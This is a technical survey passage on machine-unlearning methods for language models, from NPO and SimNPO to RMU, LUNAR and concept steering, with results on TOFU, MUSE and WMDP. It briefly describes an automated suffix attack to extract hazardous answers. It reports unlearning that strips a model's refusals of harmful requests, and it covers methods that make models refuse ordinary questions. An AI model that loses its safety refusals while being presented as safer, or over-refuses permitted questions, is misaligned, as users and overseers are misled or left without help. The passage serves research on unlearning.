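GA therefore moves away linearly and NPO logarithmically, which the paper calls exponentially slower. The logarithm comes from the weight $W$. Let $z = -\log r$ be the drop in an answer's log-probability. When $z$ is large, $W$ is about $2e^{-\beta z}$, so $z$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-\beta z}$. This gives $z \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+ct)$ for some constant $c$. Late in training, doubling the number of steps doubles the drop under GA but adds only about 7 to it under NPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

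The distance in the theorem measures how much the model's scores change on the forget examples, so the theorem does not bound the damage to anything else. Because a logarithm has no upper limit, NPO slows down without ever stopping. Only experiments can show whether this slowdown protects a real language model.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for ten passes over TOFU's forget sets and compared unlearning methods at the pass where each had its best forget quality. With two authors to forget, negative preference optimization (NPO) and some older methods exceeded the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. With ten authors, only NPO and its variants did. With twenty, only NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss exceeded the threshold while preserving most of the model's utility. Forget quality rose and then crashed under gradient ascent but levelled off under NPO, so the choice of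 stopping point mattered much less for NPO.

The same combination passed with 40 and 60 of the 200 authors in the forget set, whereas earlier methods had failed with 20. At 100 authors, forget quality reached only about 0.001 with the standard weights, but raising the weight $\lambda$ on the retain loss to 5 brought it above 0.05 and left utility above 0.55. Setting $\lambda = 12$ achieved the same for 180 authors.

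### SimNPO and the reference model

In NPO, $W$ depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen, regardless of where it started. Suppose the original model gave the tokens of one answer a typical probability of 0.9 and those of another 0.1. Both answers begin with $W = 1$, and $W$ shrinks only as each answer's probability drops below its own starting point, even though the second answer was close to forgotten before training began. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, call this *reference model bias*. They argue that NPO therefore unlearns easy examples more than necessary and hard ones too little.

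Answer length also affects how well NPO forgets. A 60-token answer contributes six times as many terms to an update as a 10-token answer, and NPO initially gives every term the same weight. When Fan, Liu and colleagues split TOFU's ten-author forget set by answer length, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half and 0.58 on the shorter half, and both figures pass the test comfortably. NPO did much worse on strongly memorized examples, where forget quality was close to zero. Fan, Liu and colleagues also point out that $W$ is near 1 for every example early on, so NPO begins as GA and loses more utility in the first passes than their own method does.

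That method is SimNPO, which drops the reference model and averages over the length of the answer. Let $\bar p = p_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ be the geometric mean probability per token, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. In its usual form the loss and the weight on the GA gradient are

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\bar p^{\,\beta}\right), \qquad W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

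The full version has a margin $\gamma$ inside the sigmoid. The standard setting is zero because a larger margin requires stricter suppression and can reduce utility sooner. The second factor of $W'$ depends on how likely the answer currently is. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.95 when the typical token has a probability of 0.9, and 0.095 when that probability is 0.05. In the earlier illustration, a model with no knowledge of Carmen Montenegro gave her genre a probability of 0.05. The push to suppress the answer is therefore weak by roughly the right probability, though the loss does not identify that probability exactly.

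Fan, Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small GPT-2 model on artificial sequences drawn from ten symbols. The sequences in each group moved at random among three symbols specific to that group, so the researchers knew the correct probabilities. When one forget group had sequences of length 5 and everything else had length 20, NPO had to damage the retain group more to forget the short sequences. When the researchers instead left one forget group out of the original training, NPO treated the memorized and unmemorized groups less evenly than SimNPO did.

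The results on standard benchmarks are positive but uneven:

| Test | Before unlearning | Retain-only model | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, ten authors: forget quality | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU, ten authors: model utility | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| MUSE News: questions on the forget set | 62.9 | 33.3 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
| MUSE News: questions on the retain set | 54.3 | 53.8 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
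| MUSE Books: questions on the retain set | 67.0 | 74.5 | 23.7 | 48.3 |

The two methods perform almost equally on TOFU, where both pass the forget-quality test and their utility differs by 0.01. SimNPO does much better on the Harry Potter books, where it preserves about twice as much of the knowledge it should keep. However, it also over-forgets, scoring zero on questions about the forgotten books, compared with 28.9 for the retain-only model.

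SimNPO drops NPO's reference model, which Fan, Liu and colleagues present as an advantage and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) treats as a defect. In the latter paper's experiments, with no term to limit how far the model moved from the original, SimNPO often caused it to drift and lose much of its utility, even with a retain loss. The criticism is fair, but NPO's reference model is also a weak constraint. It enters the loss only through the probabilities of forget-set answers, so it cannot keep the model close to the original on other text. A KL retain loss does this more directly.

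The reference model also causes difficulty when removal requests arrive in sequence. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that NPO could forget ten or twenty TOFU authors in a single request with acceptable utility. When the requests came two authors at a time, utility fell to nearly zero after a few requests. Each request used the previous unlearned model as its reference, so $W$ went back to 1 every time. Keeping the original model as the reference stabilized utility, but then the developer must store a copy that still contains everything people have asked to delete. SimNPO needs no such copy, and Fan, Liu and colleagues found that it outperformed NPO through successive requests on MUSE News.

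### Refusals as the preferred answer

Neither NPO nor SimNPO specifies what the model should write in place of the forgotten answer, and the obvious replacement is a refusal. DPO with refusals uses the full DPO loss, with "I don't know" or a similar sentence as $y_w$ and the forget-set answer as $y_l$. IDK fine-tuning, a simpler method, trains the model on the refusal with ordinary cross-entropy alone.

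Both methods tend to teach the model to refuse far too often. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to forget ten TOFU authors using DPO with refusals and a cross-entropy retain loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell to 0.006 for questions about the remaining authors and was 0.005 for questions about real authors. Their utility score, a harmonic mean that covers more measures than TOFU's, was zero.

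The retain loss failed to prevent this because it averages over all the tokens of the correct answer, and a model can start refusing when only the first token becomes much less probable. Suppose the first token of a 20-token answer drops from a probability of 0.9 to 0.1 because "I" has become the most likely opening, while the other tokens stay about as probable as before. The average loss rises by only $\log(9)/20$, or about 0.11, but a model that always picks the most likely token will now refuse. This explanation fits the run with ten authors, where tokens of the correct answers on the retain set still had an average probability of 0.60 even though the model hardly ever wrote those answers.

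Yuan and colleagues therefore use a retain loss that compares the two answers directly. For a retain-set question $x$ with correct answer $y$ and a refusal $y'$, their *answer preservation* (AP) loss is

$$L_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The gradient of the answer preservation (AP) loss lowers the probability of the refusal $y'$ and raises that of the correct answer $y$, both with the weight $1/\left(1+(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_\theta(y'\mid x))^{\beta}\right)$. The weight is small when the correct answer is much more likely than the refusal, and it grows as that gap narrows. IDK+AP combines this loss with IDK fine-tuning. With twenty authors to forget, it kept utility at 0.75, compared with 0.06 for IDK fine-tuning with a cross-entropy retain loss and zero for DPO with refusals. It still refused on the forget set,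 where its answers overlapped with the originals by only 0.04.

Over-refusal also depends on how the model is trained. When Yuan and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), DPO with refusals kept a utility of about 0.7 on every TOFU forget set, although it forgot less on the larger ones. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tuned the learning rate, $\beta$ and retain weight for each method. Their DPO with refusals had a TOFU utility of about 0.6 and passed the forget-quality test with both ten and twenty authors to forget. These methods therefore tend strongly to over-refuse, but careful tuning can reduce the problem.

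More seriously, a model trained to refuse can still assign high probability to the answers it was meant to forget. After IDK+AP training to forget twenty authors, the tokens of those answers still had an average probability of 0.70, compared with 0.13 after NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss. The model has learned to begin with a refusal, but if it gets past that opening, much of the old answer is still likely.

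### Plausible alternatives

AltPO (alternate preference optimization) replaces the refusal with an invented answer to the same question. Mekala and colleagues ask the original model to rewrite each forget-set answer with different but plausible facts. For example, one rewriting changes a fictional author's parents from a civil engineer father and an unemployed mother to a florist and a renowned chef. AltPO then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the rewriting to the original answer, with an added cross-entropy loss on the retain set. The idea is that learning a stock refusal takes larger changes to the weights because it is very unlike the model's normal answer, while a rewriting keeps the answer's form and changes only the facts.

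With twenty TOFU authors to forget, full AltPO reached a forget quality of 0.74. An ablation that trained on the alternative answers without pushing down the original answer left forget quality at about $10^{-12}$, so learning a false answer did not remove the true one. Another ablation kept both parts but replaced the DPO loss with a plain difference of cross-entropies, which reintroduces an ordinary GA term. Its forget quality was 0.14, and its answers were much less coherent.

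Forget quality also depended on the number of alternatives per question. It was 0.06 with one, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. Mekala and colleagues used five, partly because a single alternative risks teaching the model to repeat one falsehood confidently. Alternatives written by a model that had not been trained on TOFU worked about equally well (0.71), which is useful because a model that has learned the original answer may leak it into the alternatives it writes.

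### What does a user see?

Forget quality depends on the probabilities a model assigns to prepared sentences, so it may not reflect the text the model generates. Asked for the full name of a geology author from Karachi, one model unlearned with GA and a retain loss repeated "narr", while the NPO model of Zhang and colleagues gave a fluent sentence with the wrong name. But Mekala and colleagues show an NPO answer about a father's profession made up mostly of word fragments, and their tuned DPO with refusals also produced nonsense. AltPO answered a similar question by saying that the father was an actor and the mother a military officer.

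Mekala and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each answer to a forget-set question was coherent and consistent with the question. When there were twenty authors to forget, 86% of AltPO's answers passed, compared with 65% for DPO with refusals and 20% for NPO. The same paper's ablation results give 52% for NPO, so it is uncertain how far NPO falls behind. The main fault in AltPO's answers was that they sometimes changed a name given in the question.

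| Method | Questions about forgotten authors | Questions it should still answer |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | Often fluent and wrong; sometimes garbled or partly correct | Often fluent, with wrong details |
| SimNPO | Fluent and wrong, with less repetition than NPO | Similar to NPO on TOFU |
| DPO with refusals | Refusals or garbled text | Refusals unless carefully tuned |
| IDK+AP | Refusals | Mostly the original answers |
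| AltPO | Plausible false answers | TOFU utility unchanged |

Researchers disagree about which kind of answer is best for a person who has asked for erasure. A model trained only on the retained data usually makes something up, so a plausible false answer most closely matches the formal standard for unlearning. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge such a model's answers on TOFU, and it classed 74% as hallucinations. Yuan and colleagues think unlearned models should not imitate this, because others may believe false statements about a real person, who might then have to reveal the truth to correct them. They prefer a refusal or an answer with no relevant content.

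Mekala and colleagues worry that odd behaviour confined to the forgotten questions could reveal that the data was in the training set. They ran each answer through a gibberish detector and compared the scores with those of a retain-only model. On Llama-2-7B, with ten or twenty authors to forget, only AltPO's scores were indistinguishable from the retain-only model's. On a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, with twenty authors to forget, every method's scores were distinguishable, including AltPO's. Mekala and colleagues leave the choice between a refusal and an invented answer to whoever deploys the model. For questions about a private individual, a refusal seems safer than a confident invention, provided the model can learn to refuse them without also refusing questions about other people.

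### Does NPO stop too early?

The fading weight that prevents collapse can also stop the forgetting before it is complete. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to forget two TOFU authors, using NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss for ten passes. The average token probability of the forgotten answers fell from 0.89 after the first pass to 0.04 after the fifth, then barely changed. Forget quality peaked at 0.92, but the overlap between the model's answers and the originals stayed at about 0.42. Even at the best pass, a separate language model classified 28% of the answers as still implying the original.

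The overlap figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the same paper a retain-only model's answers had an overlap of 0.41 with answers it had never seen, just from shared ordinary phrasing. There is no such comparison for the 28%. But some leaks were real. After unlearning twenty authors with NPO, the model still named *The Breath Between Waves* when asked about Takashi Nakamura's books, a title that a model would hardly guess without having seen it.

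One likely cause is that $W$ applies to the whole answer. A drop of 50 in $\log r$ may come from a moderate fall in every token's probability, or from a collapse in a few tokens' probabilities while the title stays likely. In both cases $W$ is about 0.013, so NPO has almost stopped lowering the title's probability. Weighted gradient ascent avoids this by giving each token its own weight. A smaller $\beta$ would also make NPO keep lowering probabilities for longer, but it brings NPO closer to GA.

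The retain loss also contributes a good deal to NPO's success. In a test that involved forgetting twenty authors, Zhang and colleagues raised the loss's weight, $\lambda$, from 0 to 5, and utility increased throughout. Forget quality unexpectedly improved too, until $\lambda$ reached about 2, and then declined. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives the fluent wrong answers typical of one trained only on the retain data.

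NPO can do serious damage when the retain set is small. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to forget 20 real people, used 20 others as the retain set, and tested it on 20 more. NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss cut utility on this last group from 0.61 to 0.21. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a short-answer test of general knowledge, fell from 51% to zero, while accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 76% to 69%. IDK+AP kept utility at 0.53 and TriviaQA accuracy at 34%. The team tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for NPO but report no tuning of $\lambda$, so a better value might have done less harm.

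IDK+AP also depends on its retain set. After successive requests had removed 90% of the TOFU authors, its utility was also near zero, mainly because it had lost general knowledge. Adding unrelated instruction data to the shrinking retain set largely solved the problem.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a fact they were trained to forget can also appear in those steps. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) extends the idea behind AltPO to these steps. The original model generates a different, made-up answer and then reasoning that leads to it. In each round, CiPO pairs this made-up response with a new response from the current model and trains on the pair with a preference loss that, like SimNPO's, needs no reference model. Other loss terms train the model directly on the made-up responses and help preserve its performance on the retain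 set.

The test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 260 questions about public figures, half of which the model was meant to forget. A language model judged the answers and scored how much the reasoning leaked. AnswerIDK trains the model to refuse only in the final answer, while ReasonedIDK trains it to produce reasoning that ends in "I don't know".

| Method | Correct answers, forget set | Leakage in reasoning | Correct answers, retain set |
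|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80% | 0.79 | 79% |
| NPO | 37% | no reasoning left | 23% |
| AnswerIDK | 5% | 0.64 | 10% |
| ReasonedIDK | 55% | 0.53 | 50% |
| CiPO | 32% | 0.44 | 81% |

With AnswerIDK, the model almost always withheld the fact in its answer, but its reasoning still revealed it, and the refusals spread to most of the retain set. CiPO did not harm performance on the retain set, but the model still answered about a third of the forget-set questions correctly. In CiPO's ablations, as in AltPO's, training on the invented responses alone caused almost no forgetting. Using a fixed set of dispreferred responses instead of fresh ones also weakened CiPO considerably.

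The paper's results on a version of TOFU for reasoning models need more caution. NPO and all the refusal methods scored about 24% on MMLU and zero on school mathematics, which looks like total collapse, but these scores almost exactly match those of a public checkpoint that Li, Chen and Ding had rejected because it had collapsed before any unlearning. The test on public figures is better evidence because it started from the standard DeepSeek model.

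*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) introduces PURGE, which trains the model on its own sampled answers instead of fixed ones. PURGE samples several answers to each question and rewards those that mention none of 50 terms associated with the target. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Because the penalty applies to whatever the model currently writes, rewording a forbidden fact avoids it only if the new wording contains none of the listed terms. On a benchmark of real-world knowledge, the paper reports that the model kept 98% of its original utility, but unlearning effectiveness was only 11%.

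## How do representation-level methods disrupt knowledge inside the model?

Gradient ascent and the preference-based methods train on output probabilities, so they act on particular words. Representation-level methods instead train on the activations inside the network. They are meant to stop the model from processing the unwanted topic properly, however an answer is worded.

### Layers and activations

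Zephyr-7B, the model in most of the experiments below, has 32 layers, and its activation for each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes a correction from this list and adds it to the list. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the list into logits. A change to the activations at layer 7 therefore affects every later layer.

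### The RMU algorithm

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with the WMDP benchmark, trains the model to produce the same meaningless activation for every token of forget-set text. For a forget-set passage $x_f$ of $T_f$ tokens and a retain-set passage $x_r$ of $T_r$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \frac{1}{T_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{T_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{orig}}(t)\rVert_2^2$$

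Here $h(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at a chosen layer $\ell$, $u$ is a random vector of length one, and the constant $c$ sets the length of the target. The second sum is the activation-matching retain loss. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw each entry of $u$ at random between 0 and 1, rescale the vector to length one, and keep it for the whole run.
2. Run a forget-set passage through the model as far as layer $\ell$ and measure the squared distance from $c\,u$.
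3. Run a Wikitext passage through both the model and a frozen copy of the original, and measure how far apart their activations are.
4. Combine the two losses and update only the MLP weights in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$.
5. Repeat with new passages, alternating between biology and cybersecurity.

Li and colleagues train only the MLPs because they regard these as the part of the network that encodes knowledge. Stopping at layer $\ell$ also saves memory, which helps with larger models. They searched for the best layer from the third to the last, tried 150, 300 and 500 updates, and tuned the constants for each model:

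| Model | Layer $\ell$ | Target length $c$ | Retain weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

Keeping $u$ fixed matters. *Beyond Forgetting* tested a method similar to RMU on Zephyr-7B that adds a random vector to the original activation. WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5% with one fixed vector, but only to 53.1% with a new vector at every update, because successive updates pulled in different directions and largely cancelled out.

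RMU's random targets also point in broadly similar directions, because every entry of $u$ is positive. The cosine of the angle between any two is about 0.75, whereas it would be close to zero if RMU drew its vectors evenly from all directions.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, so the target is $(6, 8)$. A forget-set token starts at $(2, 1)$. The loss is its squared distance from the target, $4^2 + 7^2 = 65$, and gradient descent moves it straight towards the target. If each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, the first step moves the activation to $(2.8, 2.4)$ and reduces the loss to 41.6. After ten steps the activation is at about $(5.6, 7.2)$, and its length has grown from 2.2 to 9.1.

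Training can move activations only by changing weights, and the same weights process other text. Suppose the first step also shifts a retain-set token's activations from $(1, 2)$ to $(1.1, 2.1)$. The squared distance is only 0.02, but with $\lambda = 1{,}200$ it adds 24 to the total loss, slightly more than the 23.4 by which the forget-set token's loss falls. Training therefore favours weight changes that move the forget-set token's activations but barely move the retain-set token's.

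Unlike the GA loss, this forget loss is bounded below. It reaches zero when the activations match the target, and its gradient shrinks as they approach it, so the activations don't keep moving away indefinitely. But the target isn't based on the activations of a model trained only on the retain data, which would process an unfamiliar virology paper much as it processes any other scientific text.

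### The original WMDP results

In 2024, Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models. The table gives scores before and after unlearning. All are percentages except those for MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to score the quality of conversations.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
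| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU lowered WMDP accuracy most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered average MMLU accuracy by two points at most. Losses in neighbouring subjects were much larger than that average. Two of the three models dropped to about chance on introductory virology, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as unlearning too much. They point out that RMU gets no information from Wikitext about where hazardous biology ends and ordinary biology begins.

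The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B did much worse than RMU. The most effective on biosecurity lowered accuracy only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points. The GA-based method of Yao, Xu and Liu left biosecurity accuracy at 59.5% and reduced the MT-Bench score to 1.00. These comparisons probably overstate RMU's advantage, because two of the older methods came from image classification and Li and colleagues cut each sample for the GA-based one to 200 characters.

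RMU's effect extended beyond the published questions. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to release, and Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

Researchers also tried to force answers out of Yi-34B with an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a question. The attack succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. After RMU, 2,500 steps produced only gibberish, such as the word "More" repeated.

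### Why does a random target lower accuracy?

Li and colleagues' first version of RMU, called CUT, steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Further tests indicated that the direction made little difference and that the effect came from making the activations longer, so RMU instead uses a random vector of the same length. They attribute the effect to later layers having difficulty processing such large activations.

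Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analyze what reaches the output. They assume that unlearning has worked, so that every forget-set token has the activation $c\,u + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error. Let $g$ stand for all the layers above $\ell$, $J$ for the derivative of $g$ at $c\,u$, and $W$ for the matrix that produces the logits. Then

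$$\text{logits} = W\,g(c\,u + \epsilon) \approx W\,g(c\,u) + W J\,\epsilon$$

The term $W\,g(c\,u)$ is the same for every forget-set question and only the small error $\epsilon$ differs, so the logits carry very little information about the question. On a four-option multiple-choice test, the letter with the highest logit then hardly depends on the question and will be right about a quarter of the time.

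Dang, Pham and colleagues expected the randomness to show up as low confidence. They had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest logit at each step. After RMU, these logits were generally lower and clustered more tightly. As $c$ increased, the activations aligned more closely with $u$ and WMDP accuracy fell further, but MMLU accuracy also dropped considerably.

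The same analysis may explain why the automated attack failed. The attack uses gradients to choose which tokens to change. If the activation is almost $c\,u$ for any question, changing a token barely affects the output, so the gradients are close to zero and provide little guidance.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, relate RMU to the other families. If $v$ is small random noise with mean zero and variance $\mu$ in each entry, added to an activation $z$, the expected loss on the original answer is approximately

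$$\ell(z) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\text{Tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $\text{Tr}(H)$ the sum of its diagonal entries. If the loss curves upwards around $z$, this sum is positive and the noise raises the loss, which is also what GA and NPO do. The comparison is helpful but loose. RMU moves activations a long way in one fixed direction, and the derivation requires small displacements that average out to zero.

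### Adaptive RMU

A fixed target length works better at some layers than others. With a target length of $c = 6.5$ on Zephyr-7B, Dang, Pham and colleagues found that RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the original activations were shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were longer than 6.5, their length stayed the same during training, and the forget loss failed to converge.

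Adaptive RMU replaces $c$ with a multiple of the original activation's length:

$$L_f = \lVert h_\theta(x_f) - \beta\,\lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_f)\rVert_2\,u\rVert_2^2$$

With $\beta = 5$, the target is five times as long as the original activation at any layer. In the two-dimensional example, the activation $(2, 1)$ has length 2.24, so its target would be 11.2 times $u$, or about $(6.7, 8.9)$. An activation of length 20 would get a target of length 100.

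Averaged over layers 11 to 31, adaptive RMU lowered biosecurity accuracy by 15.6% and cybersecurity accuracy by 9.6% relative to RMU. At layer 7, where RMU already worked, the benefit was small:

| Zephyr-7B, layer 7 | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

The developer still has to find $\beta$ by trial and error. But one value can work for many layers, so the developer need not search every combination of layer and target length.

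### Other targets

*Representation rerouting*, which came out of 2024 research on "circuit breakers" for harmful output, has no fixed target. Its forget loss is

$$\max\left(0,\; \cos(h_\theta, h_{\text{orig}})\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the new activation points in the same direction as the original and 0 when the two are at right angles. The loss reaches zero once the activation has turned by 90 degrees, whatever its length. The retain loss again keeps activations on other text near their original values. In the two-dimensional example, moving $(2, 1)$ to $(-1, 2)$ would bring the loss to zero. Moving it to RMU's target of $(6, 8)$ would barely reroute it, because the cosine between the two is 0.89. Rerouting compares only directions, so it does not require a target length for each layer.

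This contrast is weaker in a real model. *Beyond Forgetting* proves that, in thousands of dimensions, a vector in a uniformly random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that the cosine between the two is above 0.1 or below −0.1 is less than three in a billion.

### Redirection towards "I don't know"

*LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing methods for leaving the model to hallucinate or produce gibberish on forget-set questions. The model should instead say clearly that it cannot answer, in a way that fits the question. Models can already do this for some prompts, such as questions about an imaginary country. LUNAR moves forget-set activations to where the model's activations lie when it gives such a reply.

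It first collects reference prompts that trigger the desired behaviour. These can be harmful requests that a safety-trained model refuses, or 200 questions about fictitious creatures, laws and places, which Shen and colleagues wrote with GPT-4. The method then averages the activations over each set and takes the difference:

$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{reference}}(h_{\text{orig}}) - \text{mean}_{\text{forget}}(h_{\text{orig}})$$

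The target for each forget-set activation is $h_{\text{orig}} + r$, and the retain loss keeps other activations in place. For example, if the forget-set average were $(2, 1)$ and the reference average $(-1, 4)$, then $r$ would be $(-3, 3)$. A token at $(2.5, 1)$ would move to $(-0.5, 4)$ and one at $(1.5, 1)$ to $(-1.5, 4)$, so the two would remain as far apart as before, whereas RMU would send both to the same point. Keeping the tokens apart probably explains how the model can still refer to details of the question, but it also means the target preserves whatever distinguished one forget-set question from another.

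LUNAR usually trains only one matrix, the last step of the MLP in a single layer. Because that step is linear, the best weights can be calculated exactly, as in ordinary regression, but Shen and colleagues use gradient descent in practice because the exact solution requires inverting a large matrix. They choose the layer that produces answers most similar to a reply expressing a lack of information and least similar to replies citing irrelevant reasons, such as danger. This choice matters especially when the reference prompts are harmful requests, because the model might otherwise treat a question about a contract as dangerous.

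LUNAR was tested on TOFU and on PISTOL, a set of fictitious contracts. When asked for the date a contract between two invented companies took effect, models unlearned with GA and NPO gave false dates. The LUNAR model named both companies in its reply and said it could not determine the date.

Shen and colleagues summarize performance with a *deviation score*:

$$100\sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2}$$

where $F$ and $R$ are the word overlap with the correct answers on the forget set and the retain set. Zero is ideal, and a model with $F = 0.1$ and $R = 0.9$ scores 14. LUNAR's scores on PISTOL were between 2.9 and 11.7 times better than those of earlier methods, depending on the base model.

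Part of that advantage comes from how success is defined. A deviation score of zero requires no overlap with the forgotten answers, and even a retain-only model can overlap with them by chance. Shen and colleagues say they aim to imitate a retrained model that explains why it can't answer, but the retrained model in their example invented a date. LUNAR is better understood as a way to get refusals, and the arguments for and against refusals in preference-based methods apply to it too.

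### Steering towards a chosen concept

If the exact direction of the target is unimportant for forgetting, a developer can choose one that does something else as well. *Beyond Forgetting* tests this idea, which rests on the hypothesis that a model represents some concepts, such as truthfulness or sentiment, as directions in its activations. To find such a direction, the researchers collect prompts with and without the concept, train a simple linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and rescale its weights to a vector $w$ of length one. They then use one of two targets for forget-set text:

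$$\text{addition: } h_{\text{orig}} + c\,w \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h_{\text{orig}} - c\,\langle h_{\text{orig}}, w\rangle\,w$$

Addition pushes the activation along the concept's direction. Ablation subtracts from the part of the activation that already lies along that direction, removing it entirely when $c = 1$. For instance, if $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation is $(2, 1)$, the part along $w$ has length 2, and removing it leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$.

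| Concept and target | Measured behaviour | Before | After | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, addition (Zephyr-7B) | Correct on TruthfulQA, single answer | 39.0% | 44.9% | 54.4 → 28.2 |
| Truthfulness, ablation (Zephyr-7B) | Correct on TruthfulQA, single answer | 39.0% | 26.1% | 54.4 → 32.9 |
| Positive sentiment, addition (Zephyr-7B) | Negative reviews labelled positive | 13.3% | 44.9% | 54.4 → 26.5 |
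| Country to capital, addition (Zephyr-7B) | Correct capital, without being told the task | 24.6% | 69.0% | 54.4 → 27.4 |
| Refusal, addition (Llama-3-8B) | Harmless requests refused | 3.8% | 100% | 58.7 → 31.8 |
| Refusal, ablation (Llama-3-8B) | Harmful requests refused | 98.1% | 1.9% | 58.7 → 38.4 |

Adding a random vector usually changed these behaviours little, so most of the change must come from the concept's direction. Steering the original model with the concept vector at inference, without training, also changed its behaviour but did not make it selectively forget WMDP.

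The changes in refusal are surprising, because training pushed only biology and cybersecurity text along the concept's direction. The retain loss should have kept the model's other activations in place, but it did so only for Wikitext. The shift apparently spread to chat requests because they are quite unlike Wikitext's encyclopedia articles. Such a side effect is useful if it makes the model more truthful, but the training could also remove a model's ability to refuse harmful requests, and someone could still present that model as safer after unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* acknowledges this risk and recommends documenting and reviewing the target concept before deployment.

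Forgetting was weaker when the side effect was more demanding. The researchers took a vector that separates mathematics prompts with five worked examples from prompts with none, and used it as the target on Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on school mathematics without examples rose from 10% to 47%, but WMDP accuracy fell only from 64% to 42%, and MMLU accuracy dropped considerably.

Ablation with a random vector caused almost no forgetting, leaving Zephyr-7B at 50.2% on WMDP. The orthogonality result explains this. An activation has almost no component along a random direction, so removing that component leaves it nearly unchanged.

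The targets differ in how much of the original activation they preserve:

| Method | Target for forget-set text | What the target preserves |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | $c\,u$ | Nothing |
| Adaptive RMU | $\beta\,\lVert h_{\text{orig}}\rVert_2\,u$ | The relative length |
| Representation rerouting | Anything at right angles to $h_{\text{orig}}$ | No particular feature |
| LUNAR | $h_{\text{orig}} + r$ | Differences between forget-set activations |
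| Concept addition | $h_{\text{orig}} + c\,w$ | Differences between forget-set activations |
| Concept ablation ($c = 1$) | $h_{\text{orig}}$ without its part along $w$ | Everything except the concept |

### Is nonsense an acceptable answer?

RMU gives the later layers inputs that did not occur in ordinary training, which likely explains why they often produce nonsense. This may be tolerable for weapons knowledge, and the small drop in MT-Bench scores suggests that ordinary conversation stays coherent. Nonsense is less suitable for personal data, because it can reveal what the company removed and leaves an honest user with no explanation.

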